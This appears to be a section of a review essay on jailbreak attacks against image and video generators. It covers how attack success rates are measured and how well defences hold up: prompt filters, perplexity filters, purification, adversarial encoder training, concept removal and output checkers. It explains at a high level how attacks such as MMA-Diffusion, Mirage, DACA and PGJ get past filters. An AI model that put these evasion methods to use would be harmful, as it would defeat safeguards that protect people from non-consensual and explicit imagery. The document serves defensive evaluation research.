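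Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much the measured success of attacks on language models depends on how successes are counted. In one published comparison, the winning attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one. They also sent unaltered requests to the chatbot Llama 2 and found that 83% succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. A paper that counts any success in $n$ tries should therefore also report the success rate of unaltered requests in $n$ tries. Counting any success in $n$ tries is still common, and *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) uses it as the main measure.

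### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

Human raters are the usual reference, but their answers depend on what researchers ask them. Yang and colleagues had six raters judge the commercial services' output on quality and fidelity as well as content. Jin and colleagues had five annotators label each picture only as safe or unsafe, and used the majority label. A badly drawn nude could therefore fail the first test but count as unsafe in the second.

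Safety classifiers cost less, but they miss many unsafe images. Jin and colleagues tested several on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 unsafe AI-generated images. Q16 caught 41% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while MHSC caught 54% and wrongly flagged 4%. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, caught 86% and wrongly flagged 3%. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images and found that Stable Diffusion's own checker matched the human labels only 59% of the time.

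The effect on a reported rate is easy to calculate. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge catches a share $\text{TPR}$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $\text{FPR}$ of failures, then the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose an attack really succeeds half the time. With the error rates above, Q16 would report about 24% and GPT-4o about 45%.

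A judge's error rates can differ between attacks and between targets, so even attacks scored by the same judge may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Perturbed images are an obvious risk. Stable Diffusion's checker, Q16 and MHSC all rely on CLIP features, so an alteration that gets an image past one used as a filter may also make another, used as a judge, misclassify the image as safe. The measured success rate would then understate how well the attack works.

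Changing the detector that judges the images can also change how defenses rank. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) rescored some of its results with a second detector of unsafe images. The attack's success rate against a filter that classifies images fell from 100% to 84%, while its rate against one that classifies prompts rose from 80% to 86%. The prompt classifier went from seeming the strongest of four filters to seeming the weakest. The two concept-removal methods were the hardest to attack by either detector's scores, so the paper's description of the trends as consistent holds for them but not for the filters.

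Multimodal language models currently seem to be the best automated judges, especially for narrow questions. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), GPT-4o judged harmful writing inside pictures by copying out the text and then comparing it with the request, and it agreed with the human majority 92.5% of the time. An agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), which concerns models that answer in text, reports that its judge wrongly flagged 8.9% of safe answers and missed 7.9% of unsafe ones. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also for language models, rarely raised false alarms but missed 23.6% of successful attacks.

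### Scoring an attack with the kind of model it was built on

Mirage alters a photo so that its CLIP embedding moves towards an unsafe target, and Shi and colleagues then use CLIP similarity to decide whether the generated picture matches that target. They score the new picture, not the altered photo, so the attack doesn't set the score directly. But the test is still partly circular, because a generator that follows a CLIP embedding will tend to produce a picture with a similar one, and anything CLIP represents poorly will be missing from both the embedding and the score. Shi and colleagues don't name the CLIP model they use for scoring. Even if it differs from the one used in the attack, it probably shares some of the same weaknesses.

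The larger problem is that a picture can closely resemble an unsafe one without being unsafe itself. In the earlier two-number example for Stable Diffusion's checker, an explicit picture had the embedding $(1,5)$, with the first number standing for nudity. The same scene with everyone dressed would be $(0,5)$, and its similarity to the explicit picture is $5/\sqrt{26}\approx0.98$. Real embeddings are less extreme, but Mirage is designed to push the picture away from concepts such as nudity while keeping the rest of the target. A picture that passes the checker because it has lost its explicit content could still score well.

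The threshold makes this more likely. Shi and colleagues set it at 0.375 for image targets, the lowest similarity among "successful generations" without a checker, but don't explain how they identified those generations. The average similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without a checker was 0.613. They report no human ratings, so I think Mirage's bypass rates are better established than its attack success rates. Having people rate even a hundred of the pictures that got through would largely settle whether the success rates are accurate.

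### When a few frames stand for a clip

Judges of generated video usually receive a handful of frames and no sound. Eight frames spaced evenly across a five-second clip are about 0.6 seconds apart, so a slap or a flash of nudity can fall between them. Replacing the clip with a written caption loses more, because whoever writes the caption chooses which details to include. For example, the caption "Two people with a bag" could describe a gift or a theft.

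Checking several frames per clip can also raise the measured attack success rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless frames, and a clip counts as unsafe if any of eight frames is flagged. If the errors were independent, $1-0.96^8\approx28\%$ of harmless clips would count as unsafe, by the same formula that gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so the classifier's errors on them are not independent.

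A judge that receives the frames in order can at least recognise some sequences. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) gives one model eight frames in order and asks about the clip as a whole, while another model examines single frames without context. TempJail lacks this comparison, although it claims to hide harm in the order of events. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, plain requests succeeded in 5.3% of generations, and 13.8% of requests succeeded at least once in four attempts. If the attempts had been independent, that second figure would have been about 20%. Success also varied by type of request. Requests about a sequence of actions succeeded 12.5% of the time, while those that linked innocent elements never did.

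In *VMDT* (2025), an automated judge received ten video frames and the prompt, and two researchers agreed with 85.5% of its decisions on average. But they were reviewing the judge's decisions, which may have influenced them. A judge given the prompt may also label a video harmful because of the request when the frames show no harm, although the instructions in *VMDT* are to judge by the frames.

### Identity, quality and motion

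For image immunisation, "success" can mean that the person is no longer recognisable (measured by face similarity), that the video looks bad (aesthetic or imaging scores), or that nothing moves (optical flow). A method can succeed on one of these measures and fail on the other two. For example, a frozen clip can still have a recognisable face and good picture quality. A single combined score would not show which kind of protection a method gives.

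An average also doesn't show how many people a method protects. Suppose the average face similarity is 0.45 and a face-recognition system declares a match above 0.5. If every clip scores 0.45, the system recognises nobody. If half the clips score 0.8 and half score 0.1, the average is still 0.45, but the system recognises half the people. The papers on immunisation mostly report averages, but an owner would learn more from the share of clips above a stated threshold.

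A stranger who makes repeated attempts is more likely to get a usable clip from a protected photo. If the protection spoils 90% of clips, a stranger who generates ten has a $1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%$ chance of getting at least one usable clip, assuming the attempts are independent. Papers should therefore report results for the best clip from several attempts as well as the typical one.

### Putting attacks under the same conditions

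JailbreakDiffBench, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, is an attempt to remove some of these differences. Jin and colleagues collected 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 from MMA-Diffusion's published set. They also relabelled I2P, a widely used collection of 4,703 prompts meant to produce inappropriate images. Their annotators classified 36% of it as harmless or irrelevant, another 35% as copyright problems and only 2.6% as sexual, compared with 17.7% sexual under the original labels. The original labels are therefore a poor guide to a prompt's content, but I2P can still be useful because an innocently worded prompt can produce nudity.

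The attack comparison used 400 harmful prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter, MHSC as the safety checker and GPT-4o as the judge. The table averages the results over seven generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev. The last column counts only successes that human annotators confirmed.

| Attack (prompt only) | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
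| DACA | 55.7% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| PGJ | 50.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

DACA and PGJ had by far the highest bypass rates, but only about one in nine of DACA's bypasses and one in thirteen of PGJ's produced harmful content. SneakyPrompt had the highest average success rate, while PGJ, which ranked second by bypass rate, ranked fourth. MMA-Diffusion did worse than SneakyPrompt on every generator, even though it has access to the text encoder's weights. The prompt filter probably explains most of MMA-Diffusion's fall from 83%. In a separate test, a word list caught 13% of its prompts and GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5%, although GPT-4o-mini also flagged 14% of harmless prompts.

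I would not rely heavily on the exact order. With 400 prompts, one percentage point is four prompts. For the last three attacks, the bypass and success rates are identical on all seven generators, which would mean every picture that got through was harmful. That is possible, but the benchmark may have counted bypasses differently for those attacks. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the picture matches the original request, although Jin and colleagues' own definition of a successful attack requires a match.

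According to the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*, human annotators could reject an attack marked by GPT-4o as successful but could not add a success it had missed, so the figures in the last column can never exceed those in the column before it.

The benchmark also covers none of the attacks that alter an input image. Jin and colleagues tested MMA-Diffusion's prompts but not its altered images, and left text-and-image generators, inpainting and video for future work. The attacks on image adapters and image-to-video generators still lack a comparison of this kind.

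### What a transfer claim should report

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a single example is enough to show that a weakness exists. The stricter requirements apply when someone claims that one attack is stronger than another, or that an attack works on systems it was not built for. For a transfer claim, I think the minimum is:

- The target's exact version and the date of the test, which would have helped to explain VII's lower success rates in August 2026.
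- The number of attempts per target and images per attempt, with the success rate of a single attempt. The plain request or unaltered photo should get the same number of attempts. For a perturbation, random noise of the same size is also a necessary comparison.
- The evaluator, the question or threshold it used, and its misses and false alarms, checked against people separately for each attack and target.
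- Which filters were switched on, if any, and how often each one blocked a request.
- Which components the surrogate and the target share, down to the weights of the image encoder and autoencoder. Mirage's results on SDXL are hard to interpret because the paper names IP-Adapter but not the version, and so leaves the image encoder unclear.

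## Defences along the pipeline

A service can check a request before generation, make the generator harder to misuse, or inspect the result. Later checks have more evidence but use more computation, because the service has already generated a picture or clip that it may have to discard. Every check also stops some harmless requests, and on a busy service these can outnumber the harmful ones.

A defence can look strong simply because researchers tested it with attacks that weren't designed to beat it. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

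### Reading the prompt

Jin and colleagues compared filters on the prompts in their benchmark. The overall detection rates combine ordinary harmful prompts with those made by MMA-Diffusion, which inflates the scores of filters that are good at recognising MMA-Diffusion's odd strings. The table separates the two groups by averaging the published rates across categories of harmful prompt, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

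| Prompt filter | Ordinary harmful prompts caught | MMA-Diffusion prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 17% | 13% | 1.6% |
| DistilBERT (small classifier) | 46% | 98% | 2.2% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier (small classifier) | 77% | 98% | 14.6% |
| Azure moderation service | 17% | 63% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 30% | 71% | 0.1% |
| Google moderation service | 74% | 84% | 9.6% |
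| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 98.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown examples | 69% | 97% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 99% | 54.8% |

MMA-Diffusion's disguise gets prompts past word lists, but it seems to make them easier to catch with filters trained to recognise harmful prompts. DistilBERT caught 76% of ordinary sexual prompts but 98% of MMA-Diffusion's, which are also sexual. The disguised prompts may have been more explicit to begin with, since Yang and colleagues started from captions that a classifier had rated almost certainly adult.

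The last column matters more when most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. GPT-4o-mini would catch about 79 of them but also block about 1,360 harmless requests, so roughly 19 out of 20 blocked requests would be harmless. DistilBERT would catch 46 and block about 220 harmless requests, and the OpenAI service would catch 30 and block about 14. GPT-4o caught the most harmful prompts, but it also blocked over half of the harmless ones, which is too many for any image service.

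### Unnatural prompts

A perplexity filter ignores what a prompt means and measures how surprising its wording is to a language model. For a prompt of $n$ words or word fragments $w_1,\dots,w_n$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

A prompt has a perplexity of 20 if the language model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, and 50,000 if a search algorithm has assembled it from fragments that each have a probability of 1 in 50,000. A filter can easily separate the two, which is why the perplexity filter in the AdvI2I tests stopped most of MMA-Diffusion's prompts.

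The filter works less well when only a few words are odd. A prompt with ten ordinary words and two of those fragments has a perplexity of about 74, because the formula averages over the whole prompt. An honest user's prompt that lists a painter's name, a lens and a few style tags could easily score as high. A threshold strict enough to catch attacks such as U3-Attack, which replace only the forbidden words, would therefore block honest prompts too.

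An attacker who knows about the perplexity filter can also have a language model write the prompt, as DACA and PGJ do. These prompts are fluent, so the filter is unlikely to stop them. The filter also doesn't detect writing inside a photo or attacks that pair a plain prompt with a perturbed picture.

### Reading the prompt and the image together

Text filters miss the sign on the frozen lake, and so do image filters that check only for nudity or blood. *ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector that checks the photo and prompt in an image-to-video request together. CLIP encodes both, and cross-attention adjusts each encoding using the other. A small network then sets the weight of each encoding in a combined result, which the detector scores against 200 unsafe concepts, such as shooting or self-harm. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes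 before and during generation.

The training data limit what the detector can learn. Ma and colleagues made 40 examples for each concept, 8,000 in all, covering three kinds of request: an unsafe photo with an unsafe prompt, a safe photo with an unsafe prompt, and an unsafe photo with a safe prompt. At least one input is always unsafe by itself, so the data include no inputs that become unsafe only in combination, although these are part of the paper's motivation. The detector may still recognise the frozen lake example, but the main tests don't measure this because they use the same three kinds of request.

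Ma and colleagues report that their detector outperforms earlier safeguards, including on prompts reworded with synonyms or altered by MMA-Diffusion. These tests are not adaptive, because MMA-Diffusion's prompts were designed to evade a word list rather than this detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could perturb the photo to evade it, since the CLIP encoder it relies on is public.

Joint moderation can also fail when the guard is a large language model. *The Price of Consistency* (2026) tested an attack on video generators against three guard models: one for text, one for images, and Llama Guard 4, which takes both together. The attack bypassed them in most cases. A filter given both inputs can detect a harmful combination, but it must still predict what the generator will produce from them.

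### Recognising instructions in a photo

*VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) addresses attacks in which arrows, emoji, sketches or camera marks on a photo direct the video. The system keeps a library of 42 known attacks, each with an explanation of how it works. For each request, the system encodes the photo and prompt, retrieves the most similar attacks and passes them to the video generator with the request, so that the generator can recognise the attack and make a safe clip. If a harmful clip still gets through, a second model writes an explanation and adds the case to the library.

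Sun and colleagues used 452 harmful requests in their tests. In 85 of them, the user supplied the first and last frames and left the generator to fill in a harmful event between them. The rest used a single photo with marks on it. They also tried 45 harmless requests with similar marks.

| Service | Attack succeeded, without VPA-Guard | Attack succeeded, with VPA-Guard | Harmless requests refused, with VPA-Guard |
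|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | 100.0% | 50.2% | 13.3% |
| Kling 2.6 | 99.6% | 61.2% | 8.9% |
| Hailuo | 81.2% | 44.9% | 13.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.8% | 42.2% | 15.6% |

The column without VPA-Guard is an independent test of the services' own safeguards, which stopped few of the attacks. The rates aren't comparable with those for VII, because the requests, photos and judge were different. The test also included no plain requests for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the marks contributed.

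With VPA-Guard, the average attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 49.6%. Sun and colleagues call this an absolute reduction of 44.2%, but that is the relative reduction, and the absolute one is 39 percentage points. The true improvement may be smaller, because the overall rates are supposed to be plain averages over the six attack formats, and the published rates for those formats average about 56% with the defence. A separate harmfulness score fell by 73%, which suggests that the clips that still got through were milder.

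Retrieving examples worked much better than the simple instruction tried against VII, which told the generator to ignore any writing. But retrieval hardly helped against marks that control the camera, and on Veo the success rate of these attacks rose from 67.6% to 73.5%.

The refusal rate for harmless requests averages 12.8%, or 23 refusals in 180 attempts. The results don't show how many of these requests the services would have refused anyway. The harmless requests also don't include any with two frames, such as a user asking for a flower to open between two photos.

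Sun and colleagues chose the 42 library examples to cover every attack format and type of harm in their own benchmark. They therefore tested the defence on kinds of attack it already covered, using attacks that were not adapted to evade it. An attacker who knew about the library would look for marks unlike anything in it. The library can grow, but only after a harmful clip has got past the defence and another check has detected it.

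### Checking whether a photo has the wrong meaning

A perturbed photo that looks harmless can still have an embedding close to something explicit, so a service can check the embedding before generation. The tampered paintings in the image-adapter study were closer to the word "nudity" than the originals were. On one SDXL adapter, Chen and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.39 for tampered paintings and 0.34 for the originals. But the similarity threshold for blocking an image has to suit the encoder. On the standard adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5, tampered paintings averaged only 0.30, so a threshold that separates the two groups on the SDXL adapter would let almost every tampered painting through.

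This check wasn't tested against an attacker who knew about it. To get past the safety checker, Mirage already moves a picture's embedding away from nudity while keeping it close to the rest of an explicit target. The same shift should also lower the uploaded photo's score.

### Purifying the photo

A service can process every photo to remove any perturbation, without first deciding whether the photo is suspicious. The methods that need the least computation are JPEG compression, a slight blur or a little random noise. A stronger method, DiffPure, adds noise to the photo and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, much as SDEdit does. The added noise hides the perturbation, and the model redraws the fine detail.

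This counters attacks that depend on faint pixel changes, such as those in tampered paintings. It is unlikely to remove a legible instruction or an arrow, because these are part of the photo's visible content.

DiffPure illustrates why adaptive attacks matter. It uses fresh random noise each time, so a perturbation optimised against one run may fail on the next. In an ordinary test, Chen and colleagues found DiffPure about as effective as their preferred defence, a more robust image encoder. When they averaged the attack's gradients over several random runs, DiffPure did clearly worse than the encoder. Its earlier success was mostly due to the attack not accounting for the randomness. Chen and colleagues chose not to test simple processing such as JPEG compression because they consider its security illusory against an attacker who plans for it.

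Purification can also remove a perturbation that a photo's owner added for protection. Vu and colleagues processed protected portraits in several ways before giving them to CogVideoX. The table compares Anti-I2V's colour and frequency changes with ordinary pixel changes computed from the same losses. Higher numbers mean a more recognisable face or a better video, and so weaker protection.

| Processing | Ordinary changes: face similarity | Ordinary changes: video quality | Anti-I2V: face similarity | Anti-I2V: video quality |
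|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| JPEG compression | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Impress | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GrIDPure | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| DiffPure | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Under ordinary changes, blurring raised face similarity to 0.63, more than any purifier did, but lowered video quality to 0.51. Random noise raised face similarity to 0.58. Vu and colleagues report that Anti-I2V's protection was more stable under both blurring and noise.

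For unprotected portraits in the main experiment, face similarity was 0.72 and video quality was 0.80. GrIDPure, a gentler relative of DiffPure, therefore restored most of the quality lost to ordinary changes but less of the likeness. It is the most useful of the three purifiers for animating a protected photo, but it made the face in an Anti-I2V portrait only slightly easier to recognise.

DiffPure made the face less recognisable. Face similarity fell to 0.33 whichever kind of protection the photo had, so the purifier probably caused the drop by turning the face into someone else's. The comparison doesn't include purified unprotected portraits, which would have settled this. A stranger who wants a clip of a particular woman would gain nothing from a purifier that replaces her face. A service that used it on every upload would also frustrate customers who want videos of themselves.

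A service can't easily tell an attacker's perturbation from an owner's. Purifying every image with a gentler method may stop some attacks, but it will also weaken the protection on photos whose owners don't want them animated. Refusing images that appear perturbed would respect those owners' wishes, but it would also turn away innocent users who had downloaded a tampered painting.

### Training the image encoder to resist perturbations

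In adversarial training, a model practises on perturbed inputs until they no longer mislead it. Chen and colleagues applied a version for CLIP called FARE. If $f_0$ is the original image encoder and $f_\theta$ the one in training, FARE solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The inner optimization finds the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the image's embedding furthest from its original position, and the outer optimization adjusts the encoder to move it back. If this worked perfectly, the tampered image would have nearly the same embedding as the original, and the user would get the picture they asked for instead of a refusal.

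The table shows the effect on tampered images with the adapter at full strength, along with the fixed try-on system. In each cell, the first number is for the original encoder and the second for FARE.

| Generator | Tampered input: nudity found by NudeNet | Tampered input: flagged by Stable Diffusion's checker | Harmless input: flagged by Stable Diffusion's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.6% → 4.1% | 94.6% → 33.8% | 7.0% → 12.5% |
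| SDXL | 54.5% → 2.1% | 95.8% → 26.9% | 3.6% → 7.3% |
| Virtual try-on | 56.2% → 1.2% | 83.3% → 7.8% | 5.4% → 5.6% |

This is a large improvement, even though the attack could change each pixel by twice as much as in FARE's training. The safety checker still flagged many of the images made from tampered paintings. Some of these were false alarms, because with the new encoder the checker also flagged roughly twice as many images made from harmless paintings.

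The loss was greater for faces. In one task, the user uploads a photo of a face to replace the one in a portrait. With harmless photos, the similarity between the uploaded face and the result fell from 0.41 to 0.29 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.35 to 0.19 on SDXL. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because FARE was trained on ImageNet, which contains few close-ups of faces. Training on more suitable photos might reduce the drop.

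The defence covers only the kind of change used in its training. Chen and colleagues caution that other kinds may still work, and the training does not prepare the encoder for a visible patch. On a generator such as Wan, the defence would also protect only the path through CLIP and leave the video autoencoder exposed. Attackers can also use a published robust encoder as a surrogate. Perturbations made on FARE transferred to other encoders better than those made on ordinary CLIP.

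### Removing concepts from image generators

Researchers designed most concept-removal methods for prompts, and an image adapter gives the unwanted content another way in.

SAFREE moves the prompt's embedding away from a set of unsafe concepts before generation. On SDXL with the adapter at half strength, it reduced the share of images that the safety checker flagged from 41.8% to 2.7%. A defence that works on the text can do less as the user gives the picture more influence over the result, and at full strength the share fell only from 85.1% to 63.8%.

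The strongest versions of SLD, which steers sampling, reduced nudity more reliably, but partly by making the generator ignore the uploaded picture. As a result, even when users uploaded harmless pictures, the outputs looked less like them.

SafeGen changes the network's self-attention layers so that nudity comes out blurred. With the adapter at three-quarter strength, NudeNet detected nudity in 17% of SafeGen's outputs, while Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 96%. Chen and colleagues inspected the images and found that some of the blurred bodies were still recognisable, and that SafeGen worked poorly when the body took up only a small or moderate part of the picture. NudeNet's score makes SafeGen look more effective than it is, because NudeNet detects clearly visible body parts and missed many of these images.

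None of these attacks had to be adapted to the defence. They altered the photo using only the image encoder, just as they would against an unprotected generator.

Methods that edit the cross-attention layers are harder to assess fairly, because the adapter adds its own cross-attention and so changes the part of the network these defences depend on. Chen and colleagues therefore left such methods out. This makes sense for comparing the methods as designed, but a service that installs an adapter on a protected model would still need to test the combination.

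### Removing concepts from video generators

ConceptGuard's second stage extends the idea to requests with a photo. It takes the unsafe concepts that the detector ranked highest and puts their embeddings into a matrix $E$. It then finds the words in the prompt that lie closest to those concepts and removes the unsafe part of each word's embedding $t$:

$$t_{\text{safe}}=(I-P)\,t,\qquad P=E(E^\top E)^{-1}E^\top.$$

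In two dimensions with one unsafe concept at $(1,0)$, a word at $(0.9,0.4)$ becomes $(0,0.4)$, losing only the part that points towards the unsafe concept. The system does this only in the early denoising steps, which settle the general content, so that later steps can follow the original prompt's details. It also uses an image editor to remove the highest-ranked concept from the photo. If the detector is wrong, the user gets a video based on an altered photo, which may be more confusing than a refusal.

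Text-to-video generators have more published comparisons. *SafeCA* (2026) regulates the cross-attention through which a prompt affects the video, and compares this defence with four others on T2VSafetyBench. The table shows how often attacks succeeded despite each defence.

| Defence | Automated judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword detection | 45.4% | 39.9% |
| VideoEraser | 43.3% | 38.1% |
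| SAFREE | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| T2VShield | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| SafeCA | 23.9% | 21.1% |

SafeCA did best in its own paper's test, but more than a fifth of the attacks still worked. In a separate test with five kinds of jailbreak, it lowered success rates, which had been as high as 61%, to between 10% and 24%.

On a second set of requests, SAFREE was slightly safer than keyword detection, but its side effects were large for so small a gain. Without a defence, 28.3% of the requests produced unsafe videos. Keyword detection reduced this to 19.3% and SAFREE to 16.7%. Keyword detection left the videos for harmless prompts almost unchanged, while SAFREE's versions had a structural similarity of only 0.19 to the originals, where 1 means identical. SAFREE's versions were not necessarily worse, because a small change to the prompt's embedding can lead to a different but equally good video, and their meaning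 barely changed. However, SAFREE also did about three times worse on a measure of how much the picture changes from frame to frame, which suggests flicker.

*TrajShield* (2026) reports a larger effect for another text-to-video defence. With the defence, unsafe prompts collected from real use succeeded less than 6% of the time, compared with 20% to 48% without it. None succeeded on Veo or OpenAI's Sora when the defence was used. Ordinary unsafe prompts are an easier test than jailbreaks, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to get around this defence.

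### Inspecting the finished picture

How much a safety checker catches depends heavily on its design, and combining vision and language doesn't guarantee that it will catch much. In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, the guard model LlavaGuard and GPT-4o both combine the two, but LlavaGuard caught only 45% of unsafe images, about half as many as GPT-4o, and took more than 12 seconds per image. Azure's image service caught 21% and OpenAI's 4%, though both wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless images. The unsafe images came from prompts about subjects such as disinformation as well as nudity, so these services may have missed some because their policies don't cover those subjects.

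Combining checkers can help if they make different mistakes. Q16 misses 59% of unsafe images and MHSC misses 46%. If their errors were independent, together they would miss $0.59\times0.46\approx27\%$. They would probably miss more, because both rely on CLIP features. The SafeGen result suggests that NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's checker would be a better pair, since NudeNet detects body parts and Stable Diffusion's checker classifies the image as a whole.

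False alarms add up as well. GPT-4o-mini blocks 13.8% of harmless prompts and MHSC flags 4.2% of harmless images. Used one after the other, with independent errors, they would stop

$$1-(1-0.138)(1-0.042)\approx17\%$$

of harmless requests.

### Inspecting the whole clip

A checker that treats video frames as separate pictures will miss harm that depends on their order. SafeWatch, which Ma and colleagues describe as an auditor for finished videos, judges the clip against a written safety policy and explains its decision, so it can consider events as well as what appears in individual frames. Ma and colleagues' main objection is that it can't prevent a harmful clip from being made. For a hosted service, that may matter less than whether the user receives the clip.

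A whole-clip check should be most useful against two-frame attacks. In these attacks, the user supplies one scene from before a harmful event and one from after it, and the generator fills in what happens between them. A checker that samples only the beginning and end of the clip would cover little more than the images the user uploaded.

Automated systems still have difficulty judging whole clips. Sun and colleagues compared their judge, a multimodal language model, with three human experts who used the same scoring guide. The correlation was strong for the harmfulness of photos and prompts but only 0.55 for the finished videos. The researchers suggest that the judge scores harm that emerges gradually less reliably and applies the safety rules differently from people.

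At LlavaGuard's speed in the image benchmark, checking eight frames separately would take about 100 seconds and would still not account for how one frame led to the next.
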